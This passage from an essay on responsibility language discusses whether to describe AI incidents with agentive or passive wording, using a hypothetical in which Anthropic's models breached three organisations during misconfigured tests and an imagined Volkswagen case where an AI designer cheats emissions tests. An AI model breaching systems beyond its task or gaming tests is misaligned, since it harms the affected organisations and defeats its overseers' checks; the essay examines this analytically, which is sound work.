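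The first wording can make the company sound like a bystander, and the second can make the breaches sound like a clerical error. The second doesn't mention a human agent either, because the passive "was misconfigured" omits who did it. Neither sentence is false, but someone who heard only one would probably look for the remedy in only one place.

To help judge how much each description explains, we can ask whether the same models would have breached anyone in a correctly configured test, and whether other models would have done so in the faulty one. If nearly any capable model would have breached someone in the faulty test, the priority is to fix how people set up tests. If only some would have, developers also need to find out what is different about those models. The answers matter for prevention whether or not the models intended anything.

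A fuller sentence would be "X set up the tests wrongly, and during them Anthropic's models breached three organisations", with a name in place of X. It uses active verbs for both the people and the models. Suchman would point out that even this draws a boundary around part of a larger system, because it leaves out whoever approved the tests or decided how closely to monitor them.

### When agent talk makes people more careful

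Avoiding agent talk altogether also has drawbacks. "The evaluation was misconfigured" would be just as true if the mistake had only spoiled a set of results. To understand why this mistake was dangerous, a reader has to know that the system being tested could pursue a task through a series of steps nobody had specified. Words such as "tried", "found" and "breached" convey that quickly.

Agent talk is most useful before anything has gone wrong. In the imagined Volkswagen case, managers who describe their AI designer as a tool for passing emissions tests will probably ask whether it is accurate and what it costs. But if one of them says "It will look for any way to pass, including cheating", they have a reason to forbid illegal solutions and to test the car on an ordinary road. The prediction requires only that the AI searches widely among possible designs and that some of the designs that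 pass are illegal, so the AI need not understand what cheating is.

Nyholm describes a similar effect among philosophers and engineers. Many of them argue that because automated cars make life-and-death decisions, designers should build moral principles into the cars. Someone who doubts that premise can still welcome the attention to what a car will do when it can't avoid a collision. Köhler's attack dogs are another example. Nobody holds a dog morally responsible, but a handler who thinks of it as having its own aims will hold the lead more firmly than one who thinks of it as equipment.

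A functional description could support the same precautions. An engineer might write that the optimiser will exploit any difference between the test and normal driving. This is more precise than saying that it will cheat, and just as alarming to another engineer. But the people who approve a product aren't always engineers, and they may not see what it implies.

Using agent talk to warn people about a system also makes it harder for them to avoid blame afterwards. Matthias's argument depends on people being unable to foresee what a machine will do. A manager who was warned that the system would look for ways to cheat can't later say that nobody could have expected it.
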